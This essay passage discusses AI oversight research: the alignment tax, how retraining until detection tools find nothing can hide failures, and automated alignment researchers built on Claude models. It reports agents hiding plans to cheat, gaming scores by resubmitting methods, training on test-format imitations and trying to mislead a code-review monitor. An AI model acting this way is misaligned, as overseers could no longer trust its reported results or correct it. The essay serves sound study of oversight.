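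Safety checks can also make a system less useful, which Ziegler calls the alignment tax. In Redwood's experiment with stories, this tax was low because strict filtering for injuries did not noticeably reduce the quality of the sentences that got through. The model could write another sentence if the filter rejected one, but an agent halfway through a long project may not have such an easy alternative.

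### Removing only the visible failures

Christiano was wary of training a system until a possible failure disappears, although that is the natural response when developers discover one. A small example shows why.

Suppose there are 100 versions of an agent. Ninety are safe, eight have a harmful tendency that the developers' tools can detect, and two have one that the tools miss. If the developers discard the eight, two of the remaining 92 are harmful, or 2.2%. Suppose they instead retrain the eight until the tools find nothing. If four become safe and four keep the tendency in a form the tools miss, six of the 100 are harmful. The tools find no problems in either case, but the risk is almost three times as high after retraining.

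Christiano would train against transparency tools only if he had great confidence in them. If developers had any doubts and the tools revealed a potential catastrophe, he thought they should treat the finding as a near miss and seriously rework the project. OpenAI's monitoring experiment is a reason for this caution, since penalising plans to cheat eventually produced agents that cheated without mentioning it.

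Combining detection with worst-case search still leaves training dependent on the overseer. The search can find a failure, but training removes it only if the overseer recognises it, so any weakness in the overseer affects every round of search and training.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that such weaknesses are likely. All machine learning systems of the time could be fooled by inputs chosen for that purpose, even systems with superhuman skill at a narrow task. The essay identifies AI overseers as a particular problem, because rewarding an agent for a high score also rewards it for exploiting the overseer's mistakes. Exploiting them is easier when the agent knows more about the overseer, which could be a drawback of Christiano's suggestion that an agent share parameters with the system that explains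 its actions.

### AI systems that supervise or improve other AI systems

Recent experiments test parts of the induction. In one, OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model. Other researchers have asked whether AI systems can improve supervision methods.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and did better than human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents this as work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are smarter than people. The experiment shows that AI systems can help develop oversight methods, but not that the resulting overseer would notice an extra nobody had thought of.

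AI agents can also repair known faults. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that, with little human help, reduces problems such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests this more broadly, on ten kinds of failure including deception, reward hacking and power seeking. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, inventing ways to train a small model and sharing their results. Each training run could use one processor for about 30 minutes.

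The agents tried to improve three to five tests at once. For each test b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score).

Chen and colleagues combined these shares using a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving two tests and ignoring a third. The rules also banned training on test data or copying answers from a stronger model, and disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

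For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better than the untrained baseline in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not generalise. Broadening X in this way therefore seems to help, although every test still measures a kind of Y that someone had already identified.

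Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. But the comparison is not a fair one, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

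One experiment came closer to the induction. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 against 156 on a general capability index). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, so the 65% wasn't entirely due to Sonnet 5's data.

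This is encouraging evidence that a weaker system can help align a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was improving a score on ten known failures, which is much easier than judging whether an unfamiliar action is harmful. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements in any of their models would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The automated researchers also cheated. A monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8, confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to mislead the system that reviewed their code. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, only one of which had reached the top three for its failure. They note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitor's success is little evidence that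 it would catch agents that were.

They also point out that an automated researcher has nothing to improve when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have written a test. They suggest training a model to predict such failures from earlier generations of AI systems, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a full test. Somebody still has to find the first examples and recognise them as harmful. Experiments would also take longer when a failure appears only after days of work, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.
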